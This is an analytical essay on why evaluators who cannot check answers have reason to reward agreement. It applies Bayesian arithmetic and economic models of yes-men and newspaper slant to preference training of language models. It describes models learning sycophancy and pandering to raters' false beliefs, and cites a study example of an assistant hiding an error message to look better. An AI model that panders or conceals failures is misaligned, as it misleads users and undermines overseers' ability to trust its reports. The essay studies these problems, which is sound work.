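# Why an evaluator who cannot verify answers has reason to reward agreement

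## The evaluator who cannot check, and the argument in outline

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer questions in almost any field, and the companies that build them commonly pay people to judge which answers are better. Suppose a rater has ten minutes to choose between two answers about what causes stomach ulcers. One attributes them to stress and spicy food, the other to a bacterium and heavy use of certain painkillers. The rater has no medical training, is not allowed to look anything up, and learned at school in the 1970s that ulcers come from stress. She thinks it about 80 per cent likely that stress is the cause, and two contradictory answers barely change her estimate, so she picks the first. She is wrong, because doctors changed their minds after she left school, but her choice was reasonable given what she knew.

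Her choice creates a problem for anyone who bases rewards on it, because whoever wants the reward does better to repeat what she believes than to correct her. She may have rated well, and the incentive may come from her inability to check the answers. If so, replacing her with a more careful or less biased rater would not solve the problem.

Her working conditions are only slightly simplified from real ones. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* describes raters who had between 60 seconds and several minutes to pick the better of two chatbot responses. Some complained that they were guessing because they had no time for research. In December 2024, Google reportedly told contractors who rate Gemini's answers to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise and to rate the parts they understood, according to Engadget's *Google accused of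 using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, so the episode is evidence about how raters work but not about why Gemini answers as it does. Time limits still matter in 2026. A freelancer told the reporter of Bianet's *Humans in the machine* that a client had sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over.

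Raters have, however, become more expert. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that Scale AI's platform Outlier now advertises up to 180 dollars an hour for American doctors to evaluate answers, and that cardiologists rank a system's responses to heart cases they devised themselves. A doctor would have got the ulcer question right. But she too has beliefs she cannot test in the time allowed, and on questions her profession has not settled, she can check an answer no better than the rater with the school textbook.

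### The terms

The evaluator is whoever scores the answer, such as a paid rater, a manager, a newspaper's reader, a chatbot's user or another AI system acting as judge. The answerer is whoever gives the answer and gains from a high score, such as an employee, a newspaper or a language model. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Here, p is the evaluator's credence, before any answer arrives, in the claim she leans towards. In the ulcer example, the rater's p is 0.8. Verification means getting information about whether an answer is correct that does not depend on the evaluator's prior belief or the answerer's word. Examples include running a program on test cases and waiting a day to see whether forecast rain falls.

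An answer agrees with the evaluator when it matches what the evaluator already believes. Sycophancy is the narrower tendency of a language model to endorse a user's view even when that view is false or poorly supported. Agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault, so the measurements that Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Preference Data to Personalization* start by checking whether the user's claim was valid. The evaluator may also be someone other than the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked crowd-workers to compare replies to a user who held a misconception. The crowd-workers did not know that user and may not have shared the misconception.

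In three collections of human preferences, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people favoured the answer more agreeable to the user by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the margin was often widest where agreement was appropriate. This is weak evidence for a general taste for flattery. The measurements concern agreement with the user's claims, so they do not settle how strongly evaluators favour answers that match their own beliefs. The two kinds of agreement are the same only where the person who asks also votes, as on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' replies to their own prompts.

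Training on human preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. People see a prompt with two or more responses and choose the one they prefer. Developers then use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses people would be more likely to choose. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes between the correctness of an answer, the rating that a person with limited time gives it, and the score that the reward model assigns. Developers want correct answers, but they train the language model to increase a score that imitates people's ratings.

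### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. The evaluator cannot observe whether an answer is correct.
2. She wants to reward correct answers, so she scores each answer by her probability that it is correct.
3. That probability depends in part on what she believed beforehand.
4. Other things equal, an answer that fits her beliefs therefore scores higher than one that contradicts them.
5. An answerer that adapts to raise its score learns to fit her beliefs, including where they are wrong.

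The score gap is the evaluator's score for an agreeing answer minus her score for a dissenting one. For the ulcer answers, it is 0.8 minus 0.2, or 0.6. Pandering means giving the answer that the evaluator is expected to believe instead of one's own best answer, and the score gap creates the incentive to do so.

Evaluators' inability to check answers is a matter of degree, and usually depends on how much time and effort checking takes. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a two-choice question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The evaluators could read the passage, and a correct verdict doubled their pay. Even before the model had any preference training, they were wrong about 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Readers without a time limit had established the right answers to the same questions,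 so the information was available, but the evaluators had too little time to make full use of it.

Assuming that she scores answers by their probability of being correct is an idealisation, since real raters also reward clarity, tone and layout, as Google's reply shows. But the idealisation favours the evaluator, because it assumes she cares about exactly what her employer would want her to care about.

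If the evaluator set her beliefs aside and gave every unexplained answer a one-half probability of being correct, her scores would no longer favour agreement, but they would also carry no information about correctness. A rater without references has to rely mostly on her background beliefs, which are usually useful.

The "other things equal" condition in the fourth premise is important because an answer can include evidence, and an evaluator who follows the reasoning may change her mind. Sharma and colleagues had crowd-workers compare corrections that explained a user's mistake with persuasive defences of it, without using the internet or other fact-checking tools. The crowd-workers tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Explanation therefore narrows the score gap, at least when the evaluator can judge the explanation. When she cannot, a fluent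 argument for the wrong answer may persuade her just as well.

The last premise is a prediction about what training does, and it doesn't require the model to scheme. Adjusting the model towards high-scoring answers is enough if the scores favour agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) argues that such training makes a model endorse users' false beliefs more often only if answers endorsing those beliefs are over-represented among the answers that the reward model scores highly. The premise can therefore fail for a particular model on a particular set of questions, even if the earlier premises hold.

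### Two conclusions, one bolder than the other

Cleaner labels therefore cannot remove the incentive. A label records an evaluator's judgement, and the usual ways to clean labels are to drop careless raters, write clearer instructions, or ask five people and take the majority. These measures reduce label noise, the errors that differ at random between people or occasions, but not shared error, a mistaken belief that many evaluators hold. If all five raters learned about ulcers from the same mistaken textbook, they will all make the same error and the majority vote will be wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives a related warning that raters' biases may be correlated because they work under the same conditions, and that quality control that looks for disagreement will not find the problem.

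The conclusion covers only this kind of cleaning. Someone who looks up the right answers and replaces the wrong labels has verified the labels, even if the work is called cleaning.

The other conclusion, that only verification can remove the incentive, is much bolder. Cleaner labels could fail while some third method succeeds, such as scoring each report by its statistical relation to other people's reports, and the five premises alone don't rule out every such method. There is good reason to think verification helps. Shapira and colleagues note that where the reward comes from a proof checker or from tests run on a program, a lean towards agreement would mean that someone had specified the check badly, whereas with preference data it reflects the people who gave the feedback. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) reach a compatible result for newspapers,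 which have less incentive to slant reports towards readers' expectations when readers are more likely to learn the truth afterwards. It is unclear, however, whether occasional checks would remove the incentive entirely.

### Three senses of "rational"

It is natural to call the rater's behavior rational, and much of the disagreement about this argument comes from different understandings of that word.

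It may mean that she formed the right credence. She had only her schooling to go on, and 0.8 was reasonable given that. This judgement is only about her belief, and it would hold even if nobody had paid her to rate anything.

She may have been right to score by that credence. The two answers on her screen are already written, so her score can't change them. If her credences are well calibrated, claims she thinks 80 per cent likely turn out true 80 per cent of the time, and backing the likelier answer in such cases rewards the correct one four times out of five, compared with one in five if she backed the other.

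Or it may mean that "reward the likelier answer" is a good rule to adopt in advance, when answerers will adapt to it. The company that writes the instructions and trains on thousands of choices decides that, not the rater. When it decides, the answers do not exist yet, and the rule will influence what they are. A museum buyer who judges an unfamiliar vase by its likeness to genuine ones reasons well about each vase until forgers learn her method and make vases to suit it.

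*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this difference mathematically. The evaluator sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever behaviour has the higher expected value under that belief. Training on her choices then produces a system that maximises how good its behaviour looks to her, which may differ from how good it is. In the paper's example, an assistant tries to install software, the installation fails, and the assistant hides the error message. An evaluator who takes a log without errors as a good sign prefers this to behaviour that leaves the error visible, though her inference may be perfectly sensible when assistants don't alter their logs.

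The discrepancy would vanish if the evaluator knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about its surroundings, because she could then work out the system's average performance without observing anything. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it shows that the right credence depends on how the answers were produced. A credence that was right when answerers gave their honest opinions can become wrong once they pander, and to correct it the evaluator would have to know how much they pander, which she cannot see either. Lang and colleagues' model deals with hidden events, not disputed facts about ulcers, so it closely resembles the argument but does not prove it.

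The premises support the claim that it is rational for an evaluator judging finished answers to reward agreement. But both conclusions about incentives concern rewarding agreement as a training rule, and the premises do not show that it is rational for a company to train on that rule.

### What the argument does without

The argument holds even if the evaluator is humble, works hard and welcomes correction. In this respect it follows Gentzkow and Shapiro, whose model produces slanted newspapers even though readers want only the truth. Earlier economic models had assumed that readers, reporters or governments preferred the distortion. If the argument is right, an employer can't remove the score gap by hiring humbler raters.

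Real evaluators may well be vain too, which complicates the evidence. Shapira and colleagues distinguish a rater who prefers a reply because it is supportive and saves face, even though she does not hold the user's belief, from a rater who prefers it because she shares the user's misconception. The argument predicts only the second preference, which they call self-agreement. A record of which reply won cannot distinguish the two, so an experimenter would have to know what the raters believed before they saw the replies. Sharma and colleagues usefully chose raters other than the mistaken user, but they graded the difficulty of each misconception by how probable the language model Claude 2 rated it, rather than how probable the raters did.

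## Why agreement raises the probability that an answer is correct

The fourth premise, that an answer scores higher when it fits the evaluator's beliefs, follows from probability theory. In the simplest case, an honest answerer responds to a yes/no question. The evaluator leans towards yes, giving it probability p. The answerer is correct with probability q, whether the true answer is yes or no, and works out its answer without knowing what the evaluator thinks.

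The answerer can say yes in two ways. Either yes is true and the answerer got it right, which has probability pq, or no is true and the answerer got it wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The probability that an agreeing answer is correct is therefore

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

If the answerer says no, it is right with probability (1 − p)q and wrong with probability p(1 − q), so a dissenting answer is correct with probability

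(1 − p)q / ((1 − p)q + p(1 − q)).

It may be easier to count cases. Take a hundred questions on which the evaluator is 80 per cent confident, and assume she deserves that confidence, so that she leans the right way on 80 of them. An answerer with an accuracy of 0.9 agrees with her on 72 of those 80 and wrongly contradicts her on 8. On the other 20, it rightly contradicts her 18 times and repeats her mistake twice. So 72 of its 74 agreeing answers are right, or 97 per cent, but only 18 of its 26 dissenting answers, or 69 per cent. A less accurate answerer suffers more for dissenting:

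| Accuracy (q), with p = 0.8 | Score for agreeing | Score for dissenting | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

We can show that this holds generally using odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds that an agreeing answer is right are p/(1 − p) times q/(1 − q). For a dissenting answer they are (1 − p)/p times q/(1 − q). The first divided by the second is (p/(1 − p))², which does not depend on q and is greater than 1 whenever p is above one half. An agreeing answer is then more likely to be right at every q below 1. As q approaches 1, both probabilities approach 1 and the gap vanishes, because an answerer who is never wrong is right whether or not the evaluator expected the answer.

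This happens even when the evaluator is willing to change her mind. Whenever q is greater than p, a dissenting answer persuades her. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.9, she concludes that the dissenting answer is probably right, but she gives it a probability of 0.69, compared with 0.97 for an agreeing answer.

The rater in the ulcer example, by contrast, saw two opposing answers side by side. If she has no reason to think one answerer better than the other, the two answers cancel out and she is back to 0.8 and 0.2, however accurate both answerers are. Better answerers will contradict each other less often, but when they do, the gap between her scores is as wide as it would be for answers chosen by coin toss. This matters for language models because preference training relies heavily on comparisons between answers.

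### Trusting the answer and trusting its source

So far we have assumed that the evaluator knows how accurate the answerer is. Often she doesn't, and then the answer is evidence about both whether it is correct and whether the answerer is reliable.

Gentzkow and Shapiro give the example of a newspaper that reports a success in producing cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the paper has poor information or poor judgement. In their model, a newspaper either always knows the truth or has information that is right more often than not. The more strongly a reader expects something to be true, the more highly she rates a paper that reports it. If she is confident that she is right, she expects a perfectly informed newspaper to agree with her, and she expects a less informed one to contradict her more often because it makes mistakes.

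Suppose an evaluator thinks an answerer is equally likely to be good (right 90 per cent of the time) or mediocre (right 60 per cent of the time). If she is 80 per cent confident in her own answer, she expects a good answerer to agree with her 74 per cent of the time and a mediocre one 56 per cent of the time. One agreeing answer therefore raises her probability that the answerer is good from 50 to 57 per cent, while one dissenting answer lowers it to 37 per cent.

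Your confidence in a claim and your confidence in its source can move in opposite directions. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* gives the example of a witness who tells you that the earth is flat. You should then believe in a flat earth very slightly more and trust the witness a lot less. Even a source with an excellent reputation can lose it this way. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2007) writes that he defers to his weather forecaster but would conclude she was crazy if she confidently predicted a rain of eggplants.

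A rater who scores a single anonymous answer mainly cares whether that answer is right. A manager deciding whom to promote, or a reader deciding which newspaper to buy, cares more about the source, and evidence about a source accumulates. With the numbers above, ten agreeing answers to ten separate questions bring the evaluator's probability that the answerer is good to 0.94. Seven agreements and three dissents would leave it at 0.59, even though she should expect a good, honest answerer to agree with her only seven or eight times in ten. A good answerer would therefore rarely produce the best-looking record honestly, which becomes a problem once answerers know what she believes.

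Audiences put more trust in sources that share their outlook. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a survey in which nearly 30 per cent of conservatives, but under 15 per cent of liberals, said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, and the pattern was reversed for National Public Radio. We would expect this if people treated agreement as evidence that a source is correct, but also if they were simply loyal to their own side.

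### When the evaluator's beliefs are a poor guide

The formulas take the evaluator's credence p as given, but it may be unjustified. If she knows that her hunches on some subject are no better than chance, p should be one half. Both formulas then reduce to q, and she has no reason to favour agreement.

Rewarding agreement can mislead an evaluator who is overconfident. Suppose she is 80 per cent confident in her leanings and the answerer has an accuracy of 0.7. She gives an agreeing answer a score of 0.90 and a dissenting one 0.37. If her leanings are in fact right only half the time, both kinds of answer are correct 70 per cent of the time, and her preference for agreement is worthless. If her leanings are right only 30 per cent of the time, she ranks the answers backwards, because agreeing answers are correct half the time and dissenting answers about 84 per cent of the time.

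Most of us are right about most of the things we are fairly sure of. But we can easily be wrong about most questions of a particular kind, such as those involving popular misconceptions or medical facts that doctors have revised since we left school. These are the questions on which we most need an answerer to correct us. An evaluator who could tell that she was facing such a question would already be less sure of her answer.

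### Reasons the evaluator can check

The formulas cover bare answers, but a dissenter can also give reasons. At p = 0.8, the odds that an agreeing answer is right are 16 times those for a dissenting answer of the same accuracy. To match a bare agreeing answer, the dissenter must therefore offer evidence that is 16 times as likely to appear if the dissenting answer is right as if it is wrong. Evidence that is only five times as likely would raise a score of 0.37 to 0.74, still short of the agreeing answer's 0.90. If the evaluator is 95 per cent confident, the dissenter needs a factor of 361.

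Some reasons easily meet even this high standard. An evaluator who is sure that 17 times 23 is 401 will see that it is 391 if an answerer splits the product into 340 plus 51. She has then verified the answer by checking each step herself.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice could justifiably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He distinguishes exoteric statements, which the novice can assess herself, from esoteric ones, which only people with the relevant expertise can assess. An expert's argument usually consists largely of esoteric statements. The novice may understand them and still not know whether they are true or how strongly they support the conclusion.

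Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from the way experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes and the opponent never answers hers, the novice has some reason to think the first expert knows more, even without being able to judge any of the rebuttals. Goldman admits that this evidence is fragile. Speed and fluency may suggest mastery of a subject, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can be quick and fluent without it.

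Goldman assumes that his novice, unlike the rater, either has no opinion on the subject or doesn't trust her opinion enough to use it. In effect, her p is one half. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) explains that philosophers have mostly followed him in asking how a novice can judge the experts rather than the issue, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage over her and makes her own attempt to settle the question unpromising. If that is right, a rater with only a school textbook to go on should perhaps be much less than 80 per cent sure, which would shrink the score gap. But the gap would close completely only if she had learned nothing at all about ulcers at school, which is hard to believe.

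It would also leave her with very little evidence. Goldman lists four kinds of evidence besides the experts' arguments: how many other experts agree with each side, what qualified people think of the two experts (including their credentials), what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. A juror may learn some of this, but a rater comparing two unsigned answers learns none of it.

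### Beliefs from the same textbook

Agreement is as strong evidence of correctness as the formulas suggest only if the answerer reached its answer independently. This means that, whether the claim is true or false, the answerer is no more likely to make a mistake when the evaluator has made it. Two independent people who are usually right will still agree often, because both will often be right.

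Goldman illustrates the failure of independence with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who hears a claim from the guru and then from a follower learns nothing from the follower, who would have said the same thing whether the claim was true or false. This holds even if the follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. It also holds if the follower repeats only 80 per cent of the guru's opinions, or 40 per cent, as long as he is just as likely to repeat a false opinion as a true one. A second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

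An evaluator may hold a belief from a textbook that is 80 per cent likely to be right. If the answerer repeats the same textbook, its agreement should leave her at 0.80. Agreement would justify 0.97 only if the answerer had worked independently with an accuracy of 0.9. If it repeats the textbook half the time and otherwise works independently with that accuracy, she should score an agreeing answer at 0.87. She should still score a dissenting answer at 0.69, because an answerer that was copying the textbook would not have dissented. The score gap therefore falls from 0.28 to 0.18, provided that she knows about the copying. If she doesn't, she will count the textbook twice, once as her own belief and once as the answer. This may be common, because language models learn from enormous collections of text that include much of what their raters have read.

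David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), argues that the principle behind Goldman's guru example is not true in general, that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples are unconvincing. Still, the calculation for a pure copyist is hard to dispute if the copyist would have repeated a falsehood just as readily. In practice, though, an evaluator who sees only the answer can seldom tell whether it was copied.

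### Disagreeing with an equal

Goldman's novice defers to people who know more than she does. Elga considers people whose judgement is as good as your own, and argues for the equal weight view: if you thought beforehand that the two of you would be equally likely to be right in a disagreement, you should still think so when you do disagree, rather than favour your own answer just because it is yours.

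The equal weight view does not remove the score gap. In the formulas, an equal is an answerer whose q matches the evaluator's p. If both are 0.8, a dissenting answer scores 0.50, as it should under that view, but an agreeing answer scores 0.94. Even an evaluator who is scrupulously fair to people who contradict her has good reason to score agreeing answers higher, because two equally good judges are more likely to be right when they agree.

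Elga supports his view with an example that also limits how far we can judge sources by agreement. You and a friend watch a long series of horse races and compare your opinions about who won, without ever learning the results. Suppose that each time you disagreed, you were entitled to be 70 per cent confident that you were right. After enough disagreements, you could be almost certain that you were the better judge, even though you had learned only that your friend often disagreed with you. Elga finds this absurd, and he seems to be right.

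An evaluator may count disagreement against an answerer only to the extent that she already had reason to trust her own judgement. If she is as unsure of herself as she is of the answerer, disagreement should lower her opinion of both. Suppose she thinks each of them is equally likely to be good (right with probability 0.9) or mediocre (0.6), and she has only their two verdicts to go on. Disagreement then lowers each one's probability of being good from 0.50 to 0.40, while agreement raises it to 0.56.

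A strange enough answer counts against its source even when the source is an equal, as the reader of the cold-fusion story found. Elga discusses two friends, normally equally good at arithmetic, who are splitting a modest restaurant bill. One works out a share of 28 dollars and the other 280. The first may reasonably conclude that the second has made a mistake, because she would have said beforehand that an answer this absurd was probably wrong.

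### Is the reasoning circular?

An agreement seems suspicious when it makes the evaluator think better of both the answerer and herself. She trusts the answerer because it shares her opinion, and she becomes surer of that opinion because an answerer she trusts has confirmed it.

Elga faces a version of this objection in the example of Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. Ann doesn't regard Beth as an equal on the subject because she thinks Beth is wrong about many related questions, such as whether human beings have souls and whether it is permissible to withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants. An objector may reply that Ann is not entitled to assume she is right about those questions either. On this view, Ann should treat abortion and the related questions as one big disagreement and judge Beth's reliability without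 relying on her own views about any of them.

Elga answers that Ann can't do this. The questions in the cluster make up so much of her moral and political outlook that once she sets them aside, she has no definite opinion about how good Beth's moral judgement is. He also denies that his view amounts to listening only to people one already agrees with. Ann should still hear Beth's arguments with an open mind, and if the two women shared most of their outlook and differed only on abortion and a few related issues, Ann would have to give Beth's opinion a lot of weight.

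This is a fair defence of Ann against the demand that she suspend judgement on almost everything, but it does little to show that she has judged Beth correctly, and Beth could say the same about Ann.

The arithmetic gives a better reply to the charge of circularity. A circular procedure would make the evaluator more confident whatever she heard, as in the story of the horse races, but updating on an honest answer can also make her less confident. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.9, she expects the answerer to agree with her 74 per cent of the time, which would raise her credence in her own claim to 0.97, and to dissent 26 per cent of the time, which would lower it to 0.31. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.80, which is where she started. She can't expect to become surer of herself by asking, and she risks a large loss of confidence each time she does. She does have to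 avoid counting one agreement twice, by raising her trust in the answerer because it agreed and then using that higher trust to score the same answer again.

This reply shows that her reasoning is consistent, but not that it will lead her to the truth. She expects to be contradicted on 26 per cent of questions, but if her leanings are right only 30 per cent of the time, an honest answerer with an accuracy of 0.9 will contradict her on 66 per cent. She should then notice that something is wrong, but she can't tell from the disagreement alone whether she or the answerer is at fault. She will start to doubt herself if she is certain that the answerer is good, but if she has doubts about it, she may decide that it is incompetent and keep her beliefs.

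Two reasonable people can therefore hear the same testimony and disagree more than before. Henderson and Gebharter (2021), in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, use a Bayesian model to show that this can happen just because they differ about how reliable the sources are, even if neither person's view of the disputed claim affects how they treat the evidence.

### Subjects with no outside test

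The evaluator can escape this impasse if she learns how things turned out, because outcomes don't depend on what she expected. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) uses simulations to compare judging evidence by whether it fits one's expectations with judging it by outcomes. It also shows that misjudging the quality of evidence harms even agents who otherwise reason perfectly.

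For this reason, Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence a novice can get. A novice can use this record because she may later be able to check a claim that she cannot check when it is made. In 2001, only someone who knew astronomy could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether there is one. If a forecaster keeps getting such things right, a novice can conclude that the forecaster knows something, even if she doesn't understand how the forecasts are made. Many of these questions have many possible answers, so a run of correct ones is unlikely to be luck.

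This works only where people can eventually see the results. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen separates subjects in which an ordinary adult can recognise success from those in which she can't. Anyone can tell whether a mechanic has fixed her car, but few people can tell a good proof in number theory from nonsense. Sometimes a layperson can judge a subject indirectly. She can't assess particle physics, but she can see that nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who build them rely on particle physicists. If outsiders can't test a subject either directly or through another subject, only experts can recognise the experts. Nguyen calls such subjects cognitive islands, and suggests that morality and aesthetics are likely examples.

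On a cognitive island, we can only choose advisers using our own judgment. Nguyen thinks advice can still be useful there, since a person with a fairly sound moral sense may well pick a good moral adviser. But a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably pick a bad one, who reinforces his moral errors, which then lead him to more bad advisers. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and emphasises that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor malicious.

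The formulas produce the same effect. Suppose an evaluator is 80 per cent sure of something false. If an answerer with an accuracy of 0.7 makes the same mistake, her credence rises to 0.90, and the probability she assigns to an equally accurate dissenter being right falls from 0.37 to 0.20. Each step is reasonable given what she believes, but if nothing outside tests her belief, the agreement makes the next correction harder for her to accept.

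Isolation is a matter of degree, and Nguyen treats the pure island as an idealisation. He suggests that high finance before the mortgage crash came close, because its tests were too obscure for outsiders to use in time. A subject's isolation must also depend on the evaluator's circumstances. Medicine is not an island, since people can see whether patients recover, and the rater in the ulcer example could have found the right answer in a minute with a search engine. But she wasn't allowed to use one, so medicine was effectively an island for her during the ten minutes she spent on the question.

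## What happens when the answerer knows what the evaluator believes

When an evaluator is 80 per cent confident, an honest answerer with an accuracy of 0.9 contradicts her about a quarter of the time and loses part of its score each time. If it knows what she believes, it can avoid the loss by telling her what she expects to hear. According to the fifth premise, it will learn to do this. Economists studied the same incentive in offices and newspapers long before today's chatbots existed. Their models mostly support the premise, but they also raise a difficulty, because an evaluator may come to expect pandering and allow for it.

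### Pay for matching the manager

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) shows that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when a firm evaluates them subjectively. He traces this reason to the firm's need to make them work hard, so it doesn't depend on the supervisor's vanity.

*Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the model, describes a manager who needs to estimate some quantity, such as the best thickness for the wall of a tank. A worker can investigate, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate will be. The manager has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the right thickness, she can judge his work only by comparing his estimate with hers, so she pays him more the closer they are.

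Suppose her estimate is typically 2 millimetres off, while his is 1 millimetre off if he works hard and 3 if he doesn't. Their estimates will typically differ by 2.2 millimetres if he has worked hard and by 3.6 if he hasn't. Paying him for being close to her estimate therefore rewards effort, even though she can't check his result.

Suppose the worker picks up a hint of the manager's estimate, perhaps from a remark in a meeting, and the hint is typically within 1 millimetre of her number. She is in effect paying him to predict that number, and the hint is a much better guide to it than his own measurements are. His best strategy is to report a weighted average, with five-sixths of the weight on the hint and one-sixth on his own finding. His report will typically be within 0.9 millimetres of her estimate but 1.9 millimetres from the right thickness, whereas an honest report would typically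 have been within 1 millimetre of the right thickness.

The hint also removes most of his reason to work, because working hard now brings him only about 0.05 millimetres closer to her estimate, compared with 1.4 millimetres without the hint.

The manager can't easily recover his finding from his report. Even if she knew his formula and subtracted her own opinion from the report, she would magnify the error in the hint fivefold, and her estimate of his finding would typically be 5 millimetres off. If the hint were perfect, he would repeat her number and she would learn nothing.

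Overcoming Bias objects that, under this model, a manager should hide her opinion until the last moment, but managers with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that these managers want to show dominance, or that they want their subordinates to know what to say because their own managers will think less of a boss whose staff disagree with her. This is plausible, but the post offers no data, and a reader commented that disagreeing with management was more fashionable in the places he had worked.

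Rusinowska and Vergopoulos (2016), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, model a manager who announces her opinion to a worker, who then reports an opinion between his own and hers. His report moves closer to hers when her rating counts for more in his pay, and stays closer to his own when the firm penalises her more heavily for favouritism. He also works less hard, largely because the model assumes that pretending makes effort more burdensome. The manager simply prefers workers who share her opinion, so the model describes favouritism rather than an honest attempt to judge accuracy. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos cite an experiment by Robin and colleagues (2014) in which many workers shifted their reported opinions towards the manager's, and those who had performed badly tended to revise theirs more.

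### What the firm can do about it

Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. A fixed salary removes a worker's incentive to match the manager's estimate, but it also removes his incentive to work hard at improving his own estimate. Prendergast also finds that the incentive to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised.

A fixed salary removes the incentive to pander without any verification, so verification is not the only way to remove it. But the salary works only by removing the reward for accuracy too. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to train it less heavily on evaluators' scores. The model would pander less, but it would also learn less from cases where the evaluators were right.

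Ewerhart and Schmitz argue in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that the firm does not have to choose between effort and honesty. A well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can make a worker both exert effort and report truthfully. If they are right, Prendergast's trade-off results both from the kind of contract the firm uses and from its inability to check the answer. This seriously challenges the bolder conclusion, because it applies to the setting where that conclusion seemed most secure.

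Competition for promotion can also make employees agree too much with a supervisor. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, find that this happens when the supervisor has a strong prior opinion and little information arrives afterwards. But in their model the firm may respond by strengthening incentives, for example by attaching a larger raise to promotion. The advice to weaken incentives therefore depends on how the firm gives out rewards.

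A firm might instead monitor its supervisors' decisions directly, but Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, warn that this can itself create yes-men. If a senior manager checks a supervisor's ratings only against her own impressions, the problem moves up a level, because the supervisor now has a reason to match those impressions.

### Newspapers whose readers never learn the truth

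Gentzkow and Shapiro model how a newspaper reports when it wants readers to think it is well informed, unlike Prendergast's worker, who wants to match one number. In the simplest version of their model, readers never learn the truth.

The reader faces a yes/no question and believes the answer is yes with probability p. Her source is either perfect or ordinary. A perfect source always reports the truth. An ordinary source has information that is correct with probability q, and it can report whatever it likes. She can't tell which kind she has, and the source wants her to think it is perfect. Here p is at least one half and less than q, so an honest report from an ordinary source would be useful to her.

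In equilibrium, ordinary sources say yes exactly as often as perfect ones, which from the reader's point of view is with probability p. At any other rate, one answer would give a source a better reputation, and ordinary sources would want to switch to it. For example, if ordinary sources always said yes, only a perfect source would ever say no. A no would then prove that the source was perfect, so ordinary sources would want to say no.

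An honest ordinary source says yes less often than this, with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The shortfall is

p − pq − (1 − p)(1 − q) = (2p − 1)(1 − q).

To make it up, the source has to report yes on some occasions when its own information points to no. Its information points to no with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, so the share of these contrary signals that it suppresses is

(2p − 1)(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q).

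If the reader thinks each answer is yes with probability p = 0.65, they expect a perfect source to say yes to 65 of a hundred questions. An ordinary source, whose information is right with probability q = 0.7, has information pointing to yes on only 56. To match the perfect source, it changes 9 of the other 44 answers, or about 20 per cent, from no to yes.

The suppressed share rises with the reader's confidence and falls as the source becomes more accurate. With q still at 0.7, it is only 6 per cent when p is 0.55. The share doesn't depend on how common perfect sources are, because even a tiny chance that a source is perfect gives ordinary sources something to imitate.

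This pandering lowers the source's average accuracy only from 70 to 69 per cent, because four of the nine suppressed signals were wrong anyway. But its accuracy drops from 70 to 56 per cent on questions where the reader is mistaken, while rising from 70 to 76 per cent on questions where she is right. Someone who looked only at the average would hardly notice that the source had become much worse at correcting her.

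Reputation depends only on how often the source says yes, so the model has many other equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own. In the least informative one, an ordinary source ignores what it knows and says yes at random with probability p, so its reports tell the reader nothing. Gentzkow and Shapiro concentrate on the most informative equilibrium, in which the source never changes a yes to a no. They justify this choice by showing that if there is even a slight chance of the truth emerging later, the model has only one equilibrium, which approaches the most informative one as that chance shrinks to zero.

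Pandering can leave everybody worse off. When perfect sources are rare enough, a rule that forced the source to be honest would raise its profits and wouldn't harm its readers. The source would then gladly promise honesty, but readers who can't check its reports wouldn't know whether it kept the promise.

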